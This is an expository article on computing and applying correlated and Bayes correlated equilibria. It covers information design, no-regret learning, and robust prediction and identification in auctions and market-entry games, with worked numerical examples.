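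Step 2, called the separation step, seems to require checking a billion inequalities. To avoid this, we can treat $y_i(a_i,a_i')$ as the rate at which player $i$ switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, and find the probabilities that make the flow into each action equal the flow out. If a player switches from heads to tails at rate 1 and back at rate 3, the balanced probability of heads is 3/4. When every player draws an action independently with these balanced probabilities, each player's expected gains and losses from switching cancel. The left sides of the inequalities therefore average to 0, and the averaged inequality becomes $0 \le -1$, which is false. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, the method only needs to compute players' expected payoffs when everyone draws independently.

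The inequalities collected this way are enough to rule out every $y$. By linear programming duality, some mixture of the corresponding independent draws is therefore a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights.

*Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) showed that the original method finds only an approximate equilibrium, though it can come very close with little extra computation. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) fixed this by replacing each set of independent draws with a single action profile. If the inequalities fail on average, at least one of them fails by itself, and the algorithm can find it by fixing one player's action at a time. The resulting equilibrium is exact and uses at most 61 profiles in a game with 30 players and two actions each.

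The method also requires each player to have few actions. In a game with several moves, the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of moves. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method can find a correlated equilibrium over complete plans in such games.

### Finding the best rule

An uncertain state doesn't by itself make it harder to find some obedient rule. If the players have no types, the mediator can ignore the state and apply the method above to the game with average payoffs. Finding the best rule is harder. Its dual program has a price $y_i(a_i,a_i')$ for each obedience condition and a value $z_\theta$ for each state. The program minimizes $\sum_\theta z_\theta$ subject to

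$$z_\theta \ge \psi(\theta)\Big(v(a,\theta) + \sum_i \sum_{a_i'} y_i(a_i,a_i')\,\big[u_i(a,\theta) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\Big)$$

for every state and action profile. In the example of one firm that gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, the right price for the "invest" condition is 1. In a good market, recommending investment is worth $1 + 0.55$ to the agency at this price. In a bad one it is worth $1 - 1 = 0$, the same as recommending that the firm stay out, which is why the agency can toss a coin there. The two values average 0.775, the chance of investment under the best rule.

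The separation step must now find, in each state, the action profile that maximizes the bracket. Balanced odds show only that the price terms average out to zero, so they don't help identify the profile with the highest total. Finding that profile is NP-hard in many games with short descriptions, even when everyone knows the payoffs and the mediator only coordinates.

The problem becomes manageable in some cases where players don't affect each other's payoffs. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) studies players with two actions each, any number of states and a mediator whose payoff never falls when more players say yes. The bracket is then the mediator's payoff from a set of players plus a separate weight for each player in it. The paper proves that the mediator can find the best private rule in polynomial time exactly when it can find the set that maximizes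 this sum in polynomial time.

If the mediator cares only about the number of players who say yes, it can sort the weights, add players from the largest weight down, and keep the best total. Known algorithms also handle supermodular goals efficiently. For submodular goals, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best payoff, even with two states.

With two states, a mediator can reach that 63 percent without solving an optimization program. It works out how often it can recommend "yes" to each player, as if that player were alone, and draws the recommendations independently. Suppose good and bad markets are equally likely, and two firms that don't affect each other each gain 0.4 from investing in a good market and lose 1 in a bad one. If the mediator needs at least one firm to invest, independent draws succeed 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent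 under the best rule.

### When messages are public or overheard

A private rule has one obedience condition for each player and action. A public rule must satisfy obedience after every possible message. With 30 firms, there are over a billion possible messages and about 16 billion conditions for the firms told to invest.

With two states, this is easier than it looks. After a public message, all the firms assign the same probability to the market being good, and each firm's choice depends on whether that probability is above its own threshold. Thirty thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most 31 parts, so 31 messages are enough. Shaki and colleagues cite *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) for a general result that, with two actions, no payoff effects between players and a fixed number of states, the best public rule can be computed in polynomial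 time for any goal.

Dughmi and Xu show that when the number of states can grow, it is NP-hard to guarantee the mediator any fixed share of the best payoff achievable with public messages. This holds even when players have two actions, don't affect each other's payoffs, and each add a fixed amount to the mediator's payoff by saying yes. With private messages, the mediator in this case could solve a separate small problem for each player.

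Public messages can be hard to design even for two players when their actions affect each other's payoffs. *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* summarizes results showing that, in a two-player zero-sum game with an uncertain state, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best public rule, assuming one of two standard conjectures about hard problems.

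In many organizations, messages are neither public nor private, because managers see what their subordinates receive. Zabarnyi (2026), in *Designing Information in a Forest*, gives an example with a supplier and three managers. The product is equally likely to be good or bad. Manager 1 buys if the chance that it is good is at least 1/2, and the other two buy if that chance is at least 2/3. The supplier needs two buyers.

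| Who sees what | Supplier's best chance of success |
|---|---|
| Each manager sees only their own message | 1 |
| Manager 1 sees all the messages, and managers 2 and 3 see only their own | 5/6 |
| Manager 1 sees all the messages, manager 2 sees manager 3's, and manager 3 sees only their own | 3/4 |

In the second case, two thirds of the time, the supplier recommends the product to just one of the two subordinates, whatever its quality. Manager 1 learns nothing from this and buys too. The rest of the time, the supplier recommends a good product to both subordinates and a bad one to neither.

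Zabarnyi studies such hierarchies with two states, two actions, no payoff effects between people and a sender who never loses from an extra "yes". If each person has at most one direct boss, there is a polynomial-time method for goals that depend only on the number of buyers or add up a separate value for each buyer. For supermodular goals, the problem is NP-hard even when the company is made up only of three-person chains, although it is easy with fully private messages. If people can have more than one boss, the problem becomes NP-hard even for some goals that depend only on the number of buyers.

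The problem can be hard even with a single agent if the adviser doesn't know the agent's type. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) reports that guaranteeing any fixed share of the best payoff is NP-hard when the adviser can't ask for it. The adviser then has to choose among lists that give an action for every type, and 20 types with two actions make about a million such lists. If the agent reports a type first, the adviser needs only one recommendation rule per type, and a linear program of polynomial size finds the best set of rules.

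### Learning by repeated play

Players might also reach an equilibrium without anyone computing it. Suppose the same players meet in many rounds of a game with known payoffs. A player's swap regret after $T$ rounds is the most they could have gained by replacing each of their actions with a fixed substitute, for example by staying out in every round in which they invested:

$$R_i = \max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i\big(\varphi(a_i^t),a_{-i}^t\big) - u_i\big(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t\big)\Big].$$

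We can treat the record of play as a recommendation rule that recommends each action profile with the frequency at which it occurred. The average regret $R_i/T$ is then exactly what player $i$ could gain by disobeying this rule. If every player's swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria, even though each player learns separately. If this holds only for regret against fixed actions, the record approaches the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

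*Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) extends this to players who draw new private types each round. The set of equilibria that play approaches depends on which substitutions players have learned not to regret.

| Substitutions that the player considers | What play approaches |
|---|---|
| For each type, one fixed action throughout | A coarse version of agent normal form correlated equilibrium |
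| For each type and action, another action | Agent normal form correlated equilibrium |
| Acting as another type would, then changing the action | Communication equilibrium |
| For each complete plan, another plan | Strategic form correlated equilibrium |

The last three sets contain only Bayes correlated equilibria, but they leave out many of them. The players choose independently in each round, given their own types, so the record can't depend on a state that none of them knows anything about. For example, two firms that do no research will learn to stay out, no matter how long they play. If an agency sends the firms messages each round, the messages act as types. By the equivalence theorem, the firms then learn a Bayes correlated equilibrium of the original game, though perhaps not the one the agency wants.

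Fujii's algorithm for the third kind of regret, which covers both lying and disobeying, runs in polynomial time. The total regret grows with the square root of $T$, the number of rounds, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. The number of types has little effect because the regret depends only on its logarithm.

Computing and learning can become slow again when the equilibrium must meet an additional requirement. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) studies correlated equilibria whose recommendations have no value to the players as information. Approximating one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when each player interacts with at most three others. Any method for learning one needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players.

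### Solvers and how far they have been tested

Pathak, Oad and colleagues (2026), in *Game, Set, Quantum*, tried to avoid the long list of probabilities by having a quantum circuit draw the recommendations. The circuit for eight players has 48 adjustable angles, while an unrestricted rule has 65,280 free numbers. In their game, each player chooses one of two resources and loses more as more players choose the same one. On average, half the players have a private reason to prefer one of the resources. They simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer and did five training runs for each number of players.

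| Players | Best total payoff | Circuit's average total payoff | Obedient runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.700 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 1.252 | 0.847 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 1.727 | 1.159 | 4 of 5 |

The circuit did better than two standard learning methods that can't correlate the players' actions, but with eight players it reached only two thirds of the best payoff. Training with eight players took about 6.3 hours per run. The exact linear program took 0.14 seconds with six players. With ten, it took 666 seconds and used 2.9 gigabytes of memory. When Pathak and colleagues simulated the noise of two IBM quantum processors with two and four players, none of the trained rules remained obedient.

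This game is also easier to solve than its size suggests, because its players are interchangeable and a rule only has to specify how many players of each type choose each resource. For ten players, this reduces the program from 1,048,576 unknowns to 286. For 30 players, the program would have only 5,456 unknowns.

Games that unfold over time are also harder because the best recommendation may depend on everything that has happened so far. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, give an algorithm that comes close to the best correlated equilibrium in such games. Its running time is polynomial in $1/(\epsilon\delta(1-\gamma))^{n+1}$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in the mediator's payoff, $\delta$ is the allowed violation of obedience, $\gamma$ is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and $n$ is the number of players. This bound still grows exponentially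 with $n$.

A mediator that doesn't need the best rule can handle larger games. In *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026), a coordinator recommends to airlines which aircraft should leave the gate. It doesn't know the airlines' exact costs, so it requires each recommendation to be worth following with at least a chosen probability, instead of on average over the possible costs. To avoid listing every combination of departures, the algorithm finds several pure Nash equilibria and mixes them. In simulations with up to 210 aircraft ready to leave per hour, it cut total delay by up to about 8.9 percent compared with first come, first served. But mixing pure Nash equilibria can miss better rules, as it does in chicken.

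## What does the concept predict when nobody knows what the players know?

Bergemann and Morris have mostly applied Bayes correlated equilibrium to settings without a mediator. They imagine an analyst who knows the basic game and the minimum that the players know, but not what else they may have learned. By the equivalence theorem, anything true of every Bayes correlated equilibrium is true of every Bayes Nash equilibrium the players might reach, whatever they have learned. Bergemann and Morris call such a property a robust prediction.

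Analysts need predictions that don't depend on knowing what the players know. Bergemann and Morris (2013) point out that information is in people's minds and very hard to observe, yet small differences in it can change what people do. They add that it is often easier to work out what could happen across all information structures than under a single one.

We found that the single firm, which gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, can invest in bad markets at most 55 percent as often as in good ones. If an analyst sees it invest in every good market and 70 percent of bad ones, no information the firm might have could explain that. The analyst must have the wrong payoffs or the wrong prior, or the firm isn't maximizing its expected payoff.

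The analyst finds the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity by imagining a mediator who wants to maximize or minimize it. With two firms and a bonus of 0.1 for investing together, we found that an agency could get at most 1.72 firms to invest on average. The same limit applies if no agency exists and the firms learn about the market from newspapers, consultants or each other.

The randomness in a decision rule now represents information the analyst can't see. Suppose the firm invests in 40 percent of bad markets, with no visible pattern. It may have read a misleading report in those markets and an accurate one in the rest. An analyst who sees only the market and the decision has to describe the decision by a probability, even if the firm didn't randomize. Similarly, correlated recommendations describe firms that have read some of the same reports.

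If the analyst knows that the players have at least certain signals, those signals become the players' types and the set of possible outcomes shrinks.

### How low can bids go in an auction?

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders compete for an object that is worth the same to both, such as the right to drill for oil. Its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. The seller's revenue depends heavily on what the bidders know.

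| What the bidders know | Average winning bid |
|---|---|
| Neither knows anything about the value | 0.5 |
| Both know the value | 0.5 |
| One knows the value and the other knows nothing | 0.333 |
| Each has a signal, and the value is the higher of the two signals | 0.167 |

The average can't exceed 0.5, because the bidders would then lose money and could do better by bidding 0. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris worked out the lowest possible bids in 2017, and *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* restates their result. Suppose the winning bid is always a fraction $k$ of the value, and each bidder wins half the time. A bidder could replace every bid below $kx$ with $kx$, and would then win whenever the value is below $x$. Over those cases, the old and new plans earn

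$$\int_0^x \tfrac12(1-k)v\,dv = \tfrac{1-k}{4}\,x^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^x (v-kx)\,dv = \left(\tfrac12-k\right)x^2.$$

Obedience requires the old plan to earn at least as much, so $k \ge 1/3$.

The last row of the table reaches this limit. The signals are independent, and each is below $s$ with probability $\sqrt{s}$, so the higher one is uniform between 0 and 1. Each bidder bids a third of their signal. A bidder with signal $s$ expects $\tfrac23 s^{3/2}$ from this bid and the same from any higher bid up to 1/3. With a higher bid, the bidder also wins in some cases where the object is worth more than the bid, but paying more in the cases they would have won anyway cancels this gain.

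For $n$ bidders and any distribution of values, let $v(q)$ be the value that a fraction $q$ of objects fall below, and let $B(q)$ be the corresponding winning bid. With $\alpha = (n-1)/n$, the general result is

$$B(q) \ge \frac{1}{q^\alpha}\int_0^q \alpha\,y^{\alpha-1}\,v(y)\,dy.$$

When values are uniform, the right-hand side is $\frac{n-1}{2n-1}\,q$. With ten bidders, the seller gets at least about 0.24 on average. As the number of bidders grows, this guarantee only approaches 0.25, half the object's average value.

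### How much can an economy fluctuate?

Bergemann and Morris also describe a 2015 result, obtained with Tibor Heumann, about how information affects total output. Suppose there are very many firms, and each wants its output to match its productivity, $\theta_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$. The shock $\theta$ affects the whole economy, and $\varepsilon_i$ affects only firm $i$. All the shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the variance is 1 for $\theta$ and 3 for each $\varepsilon_i$.

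If every firm knows its own productivity, it produces $\theta + \varepsilon_i$. The firms' own shocks cancel out across the economy, so average output is $\theta$, with a variance of 1. If no firm knows anything, output doesn't vary. With partial information, the variance of average output can be greater than 1.

Now suppose each firm sees only the combined signal $s_i = 3\theta + \varepsilon_i$. Its best estimate of its productivity is

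$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_i,s_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(s_i)}\,s_i = \frac{3+3}{9+3}\,s_i = 1.5\,\theta + 0.5\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Average output is then $1.5\,\theta$, with a variance of 2.25. Each firm makes the best estimate it can, but it can't tell shocks that affect everyone from its own, so it responds too strongly to the common shocks and too weakly to its own.

No information structure with normally distributed signals that treats the firms alike can produce a higher variance. The general limit, in terms of the standard deviations of the two kinds of shock, is

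$$\frac{\big(\sigma_\theta + \sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\big)^2}{4}.$$

As the economy-wide shock shrinks to zero, this limit falls only to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/4$, or 0.75 in the example. Total output can therefore fluctuate even when average productivity hardly changes, if each firm's signal mixes its own shock with something that all the firms see. Each of these signals is an exact function of the shocks, with no added randomness.

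### Inferring payoffs from firms' decisions

An analyst can also work backward from what people do to the payoffs that could explain it under some information structure. Bergemann and Morris call this robust identification. They study games in which each person's best action is a linear function of the state and average action they expect. In these games, an analyst who makes no assumptions about information can't tell, even from data on both states and actions, whether people want to match each other or do the opposite.

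*Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (Magnolfi and Roncoroni, 2020) applies the idea to firms deciding whether to enter a market. In its simplest example, firm $i$ earns $\varepsilon_i$ by entering alone and $\varepsilon_i - 0.5$ if its rival enters too. Each $\varepsilon_i$ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the analyst wants to estimate the −0.5.

If each firm knows only its own $\varepsilon_i$, it enters when $\varepsilon_i$ is above 0.2. Its rival then enters 40 percent of the time, which lowers the firm's payoff from entering by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ on average. Both firms enter in 16 percent of markets. If the firms know each other's payoffs, both enter only when $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are both above 0.5, which happens in 6 percent of markets. An analyst who sees the 16 percent and wrongly assumes that the firms know each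 other's payoffs will conclude that a rival's entry lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

| What the firms really know | Estimate if the analyst assumes they know both payoffs | Estimate from Bayes correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both payoffs | −0.50 | −1 to −0.47 |
| One firm knows both, the other only its own | −0.36 | −1 to −0.31 |
| Only their own | −0.20 | −1 to −0.33 |

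Magnolfi and Roncoroni consider only effects between −1 and 0, so the data put no lower limit on the estimate here. But the range always contains the true value, while the other method gives it only when its assumption is right.

They then study 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy in 2013, where cooperatives, independent Italian groups and French groups decide whether to open large supermarkets. They want to know whether a big shopping mall, which has its own grocery store, makes a market less profitable for these groups, and they assume only that each group knows at least its own payoffs. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the effect of a mall, in standard deviations of the part of profits that the researchers can't observe.

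| Effect of a mall on | Bayes correlated equilibrium | Groups know each other's payoffs | Groups know only their own payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 | −2.03 to −1.19 |
| Italian groups | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
| French groups | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 | −1.30 to −0.46 |

On average, the intervals in the first column are 1.6 times as wide as those in the second and five times as wide as those in the third. Every interval in the first column includes zero, so without assumptions about information the data don't show whether malls hurt supermarkets. The other two methods also restrict which equilibrium the groups play, and the third assumes that the groups' unobserved payoffs are unrelated.

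With unlimited data and correct assumptions, the intervals in the second column would lie inside those in the first. The interval for French groups doesn't, which could be due to chance or could mean that the groups don't know each other's payoffs.

### Inferring values from bids

Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani, who wrote *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, apply the same approach to auctions. Let $\phi(b)$ be the observed frequency of each list of bids $b$, and let $x(v \mid b)$ be the unknown probability that the object was worth $v$ when the bids were $b$. For every bidder $i$, bid $b_i$ and alternative bid $b_i'$, obedience requires

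$$\sum_{v,\,b_{-i}} \phi(b)\,x(v \mid b)\,\big[u_i(b,v) - u_i\big((b_i',b_{-i}),v\big)\big] \ge 0.$$

These conditions are linear in $x$, so a linear program can find the highest and lowest average values that fit the bids. If no $x$ satisfies them, the analyst can reject the model. The method still works if the bidders had different information in each auction, because a mixture of Bayes correlated equilibria is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

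Their data come from auctions of offshore oil tracts near Louisiana and Texas. They use the 584 auctions with exactly two bidders, where the average bid was about $991 an acre. They assume that the value of an acre follows a normal distribution cut off at 0 and $40,000. They estimate that the mean of that normal distribution is between 0 and about $4,000 and its standard deviation is between almost 0 and $6,000.

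The ranges can also be wide because data are limited. In one simulation, the true parameter of the value distribution is 0.2. With unlimited data, an analyst who doesn't know what the bidders know could narrow it down to between 0.17 and 0.22. With 100 auctions, the 95 percent range is 0.04 to 0.66, and with 500 it is 0.15 to 0.28.

In one case, the analyst loses nothing by dropping assumptions about information. Suppose each bidder knows their own value, the values are independent, and bids vary continuously. Let $G(b' \mid b)$ be the probability that the highest rival bid is below $b'$ when the bidder bids $b$, and let $g$ be its density. The bidder chooses $b'$ to maximize $(v-b')\,G(b' \mid b)$. Since $b$ is the best choice, the derivative is zero there, which gives

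$$v = b + \frac{G(b \mid b)}{g(b \mid b)}.$$

If a bidder bids 40 and, given that bid, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the bidder's value must be $40 + 0.4/0.01 = 80$. The analyst can estimate both the 0.4 probability of winning and the 0.01 density of the highest rival bid from the bids, whatever the bidders knew about each other.

### When the analyst sees only the actions

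Analysts often know how likely each state is and how often people take each action, but not which actions they take in each state. In *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, Doval and Eilat (2023) ask which action frequencies are consistent with some Bayes correlated equilibrium.

The firm can stay out, make a small investment that gains 0.55 in a good market and loses 0.45 in a bad one, or make a large investment that gains 0.85 or loses 1.15. Good and bad markets are equally likely. Staying out is best if the firm believes the probability of a good market is at most 0.45, the small investment is best from 0.45 to 0.7, and the large one is best at 0.7 or above.

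The firm's beliefs have to average out to the prior of 0.5. If $f_0$, $f_S$ and $f_L$ are the frequencies of staying out, investing a little and investing a lot, some information can explain them exactly when

$$0.45\,f_S + 0.7\,f_L \;\le\; 0.5 \;\le\; 0.45\,f_0 + 0.7\,f_S + f_L.$$

The left side is the lowest average belief that fits the firm's actions, and the right side is the highest. A firm that makes each investment half the time fails the test, because its average belief would be at least 0.575. A firm that never invests also fails, because its average belief would be at most 0.45. But a firm that stays out 90 percent of the time and otherwise makes the large investment passes, because its average belief could be as high as 0.505.

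With more than two states, Doval and Eilat apply the left-hand inequality to each state and add a condition for each pair of actions. The agent's expected gain from one action over the other, averaged over the most favorable beliefs that fit the observed actions, must be at least as large as it is under the prior. They prove that these conditions are sufficient for a single agent and extend the result to some games with several players, including ones where the players form a ring and each cares about one neighbor's action. For other games, an analyst can run a linear program like the one for auctions.

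### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The concept sometimes rules out very little. Consider a monopolist whose customers value a product at 1, 2 or 3 in equal numbers, and who can produce it for free. Without further information, the best price is 2, which gives an average profit of 4/3 per customer and leaves customers an average gain of 1/3. Now suppose the monopolist learns something about each customer and can charge different groups different prices. Bergemann and Morris report a theorem, proved with Benjamin Brooks, that any combination of average profit and customer gain can then arise if it satisfies three obvious limits: the customers don't lose, the monopolist earns at least 4/3, and the two together get at most 2, the average value of the product.

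To see how, divide the customers like this:

| Group | Share of customers | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In each group, the monopolist earns the same from any price that equals some customer's value, so its total profit is 4/3 whichever of these prices it charges. If it charges the lowest such price in each group, everyone buys and customers gain 2/3 on average, but if it charges the highest, they gain nothing. An analyst who doesn't know what the monopolist knows therefore can't say whether price discrimination helps or hurts customers.

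Wide bounds can still show which conclusions depend on an assumption. Magnolfi and Roncoroni ask what would happen if regulators removed the malls from eight small Italian markets that have a mall but no other large supermarket. If they assume that the supermarket groups know each other's payoffs, removing the malls makes competition between supermarkets more likely. Without this assumption, it could make competition more or less likely, so the data alone don't support a ban.

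The bounds also narrow when the firms' observable characteristics vary more. In one simulated game, the actual effect of a rival's entry is to lower a firm's payoff by 1. When the characteristics range from −1 to 1, the estimated effect is between −2.19 and −0.82. When they range from −3 to 3, it is between −1.06 and −0.88. Extreme characteristics make it nearly certain that one firm will enter or stay out, so the analyst can see how its rival behaves in each case.

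Predictions about a new policy are also tighter if the analyst assumes that the policy won't change what the players know. Suppose a firm that gains 0.55 in good markets invests in all of them and in no bad ones, and then a tax cuts the gain to 0.4. If the firm's information might change too, it could invest anywhere from 0 to 70 percent of the time. But its past choices show that it can tell the markets apart, so with the same information it will still invest exactly half the time. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris generalized this idea with a method in which the players use the same signals to choose actions in the old and new games. In the Italian study, this method made the predictions about 20 percent narrower on average.

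Another option is a stricter definition of equilibrium. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* uses one that rules out regret after the fact and gives estimates at least as narrow as those from Bayes correlated equilibrium. The requirement makes sense for firms that can observe their rivals and revise their decisions, but less so for bidders in a single auction.

The predicted ranges will keep some of their width however much data the analyst collects. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni fix the payoffs at their best-fitting values, the ranges narrow by only about 30 percent. Most of the remaining width comes from the many things the groups might know.
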